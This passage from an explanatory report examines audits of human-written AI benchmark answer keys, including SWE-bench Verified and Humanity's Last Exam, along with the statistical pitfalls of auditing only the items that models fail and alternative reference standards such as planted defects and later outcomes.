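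To measure whether discussion makes raters more accurate, researchers would have to record each person's verdict before and after discussing items with known answers. The panels in earlier sections can't show this, because the agreed verdicts of the three breast pathologists and of MIT's two incident reviewers were themselves the reference standard. Developers can still learn from a discussion why raters disagree, and they should keep the original votes, since the final consensus doesn't show how uncertain the label was.

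### Audits of AI benchmarks

Benchmarks for AI systems have answer keys written by people, and several teams have gone back to check them.

#### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified itself came from an audit. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers experienced in Python screened 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. They first had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's team had carefully labelled. Three developers reviewed each problem separately, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them reported a serious fault, which removed 68% of the problems. OpenAI expected this rule to discard some sound problems, and accepted that to have more confidence in the 500 it kept.

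Many faulty problems still got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, covering 138 of the 500 problems. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

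- In 35.5%, the tests demanded one particular way of writing the solution and so rejected others that worked.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

That is 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark even if the other 362 are all sound.

Three independent reviewers who each caught 80% of faulty problems would together miss fewer than 1% of them. The first screening missed a much larger share. It removed about 1,160 problems, and even if all of those were faulty, the 82 it missed are about 7% of all the faulty problems found. The second audit may have applied a stricter standard, but some faults were probably also hard for everyone to see.

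One example suggests why. The tests for one problem use a function called "get_annotation", whose name isn't in the problem description. A programmer who fixes the problem but gives the function a different name will fail. A reviewer could easily miss this, but someone investigating why a good solution failed would find it quickly.

METR's check of failed patches found only one problem out of 27 where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit. METR examined particular patches, which may have been bad even where the tests were unfair. OpenAI examined whether the tests and descriptions were fair, and looked only at problems that its model often failed.

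#### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI made Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in more than 100 subjects. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, competing for a $500,000 prize pool. The makers first screened out questions that leading AI models could already answer.

Screening out the questions that models get right raises the share of questions whose answer key is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose also that models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions but never match a wrong key. Screening then leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

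The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the experts who reviewed the questions spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answers fully. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, later used human and AI review to compare the chemistry and biology answers with published research, and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading.

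Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, which made Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), ran a bug bounty that invited outsiders to report errors. These reviewers decide whether to take part and which questions to look at, so a question without a complaint may never have been checked. According to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the makers partly replicated FutureHouse's findings and launched HLE-Rolling, a version they update regularly. There is now also HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined set of 1,000 questions, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge.

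*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a separate revision by a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team recruited reviewers through two outside suppliers. Most were researchers with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine or computer science.

The work had two stages. First, outside experts judged each question, its answer and the accompanying explanation, while several AI models attempted the question eight times. Alibaba's own experts then decided whether to keep it. For questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, models suggested others, and the internal experts chose or combined them. The result was:

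| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Left as uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 46% overstates how many questions had a fault that affected scores, because it includes some in which only the explanation needed correcting. The models' scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 points, from 14% to 52%, on text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 10 points on all text-only questions. If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the text-only questions (10 ÷ 38). Four other models' scores imply the same share.

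The revision raised whole-exam scores by 8 to 12 points for the seven models in the results table. It broke one tie but otherwise left their order unchanged. A faulty key can therefore badly understate models' abilities and still rank them correctly.

Higher scores don't prove that the new answers are right, because the reviewers could see models' solutions and suggested repairs. If they moved an answer closer to what models tend to produce, scores would rise whether or not the revision was correct.

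One revision shows how a correction can be debatable. In speculative decoding, a method for speeding up language models, a "draft" model proposes words and a "target" model accepts or rejects them. The question was what share of proposals the target should accept if the same model plays both roles. The original answer was slightly less than all of them, because computer chips introduce small numerical differences between the two steps. The revised answer, all of them, is right in theory, but someone who has run such a system might defend the original.

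### Auditing only the items that models get wrong

Checking the items on which a good model disagrees with the key is an efficient way to find errors. In OpenAI's audit, more than half of these items were faulty. However, such an audit can raise the model's score but never lower it, because it misses items where the model agrees with a wrong key. Rechecking only the disagreements between a person and an AI evaluator has the same limitation.

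METR's maintainers found that some tests in SWE-bench Verified are too lenient. Auditors reviewing o3's failures would have no reason to examine those tests.

A model may also match a faulty key because it has seen the answer before. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. If auditors had reviewed only the problems that GPT-5.2 failed, they might have missed this one and left the benchmark with a faulty problem that favours models that have already seen the answer.

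How much the selection matters depends on how many possible answers a question has. On a yes-or-no question, if the model and the key are both wrong, they always agree. On a question with thousands of possible answers, they will seldom give the same wrong answer by chance, so most faulty keys will show up as disagreements. The main exceptions are shared misconceptions and memorised answers.

The remedy is to audit a random sample of the other items too. If OpenAI had also reviewed 100 of the remaining 362 problems and found no faults, the 95% confidence interval for the fault rate among the 362 would have run from 0% to about 4%. Auditors also should not know which items the model failed, because knowing could make them look harder for faults that would excuse the failures.

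Zhai and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by having experts review every question. Widespread failure by the models could trigger a further review of a question, but the team did not treat agreement among models as proof that the key was right.

### References that don't rest on opinion

Some reference standards avoid the question of whose verdict to trust:

| Reference | Main cost | Where it is unavailable |
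|---|---|---|
| Planted defects | Making realistic ones and hiding them among ordinary items | Where people disagree about what a defect is |
| Physical tests | Laboratory work and sometimes the item itself | Questions of quality or meaning |
| Computer checks | Writing a check that accepts every right answer and no wrong one | Most open-ended writing and advice |
| Later outcomes | Waiting, and keeping track of every case | Where the verdict changes the outcome |

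People's judgment still plays some part in each. For the Miami-Dade study, 13 volunteers left 2,711 latent prints, so the researchers knew who had made every one. But three certified examiners rated the difficulty of 320 of these, and the researchers used the ratings to choose the mix of 80 in the test. The error rates therefore depended partly on the examiners' idea of a realistic mix. Planted defects may also differ from natural ones, as the machine-cut cracks at Purdue probably did.

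Physical tests are the most convincing but often the hardest to use routinely. A factory can't cut open every weld it wants to sell. A laboratory culture can confirm tuberculosis, but only for patients who have given a sample.

Computer checks are easy to run once written, but SWE-bench Verified shows that writing them is hard. They work best when a wrong answer leads to a contradiction that anyone can verify. The official answer to one mathematics question in Humanity's Last Exam was a general formula. Calculating the first few cases directly gave different numbers, which showed that the formula was wrong, whatever its author's credentials.

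Later outcomes are useful for the cases an inspector passes, like the pneumonia patients who came back within ten days, but less useful for flagged cases, because the treatment or repair that follows can remove the evidence. They also arrive too late for a developer who has to decide this month whether to use an AI judge.

The gaps are largest where answers depend on interpretation. Among the exam questions that failed Alibaba's first check, reviewers marked roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities as uncertain. In mathematics and biology, they could usually judge whether the answer was right. Physics has objective answers, so "uncertain" sometimes means only that the available reviewers couldn't tell whether an answer was right.

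A developer can also test labellers on a few items with known answers. If labellers catch 40 of 50 planted violations, their detection rate is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 90%. Latent-class models can estimate this rate without planted items, but only by making assumptions about shared errors. The estimate from planted items applies only to violations like the planted ones. For example, a developer can add a sentence to a summary that contradicts the source document to measure how often graders miss factual errors, but this doesn't show whether the graders have good taste in summaries.
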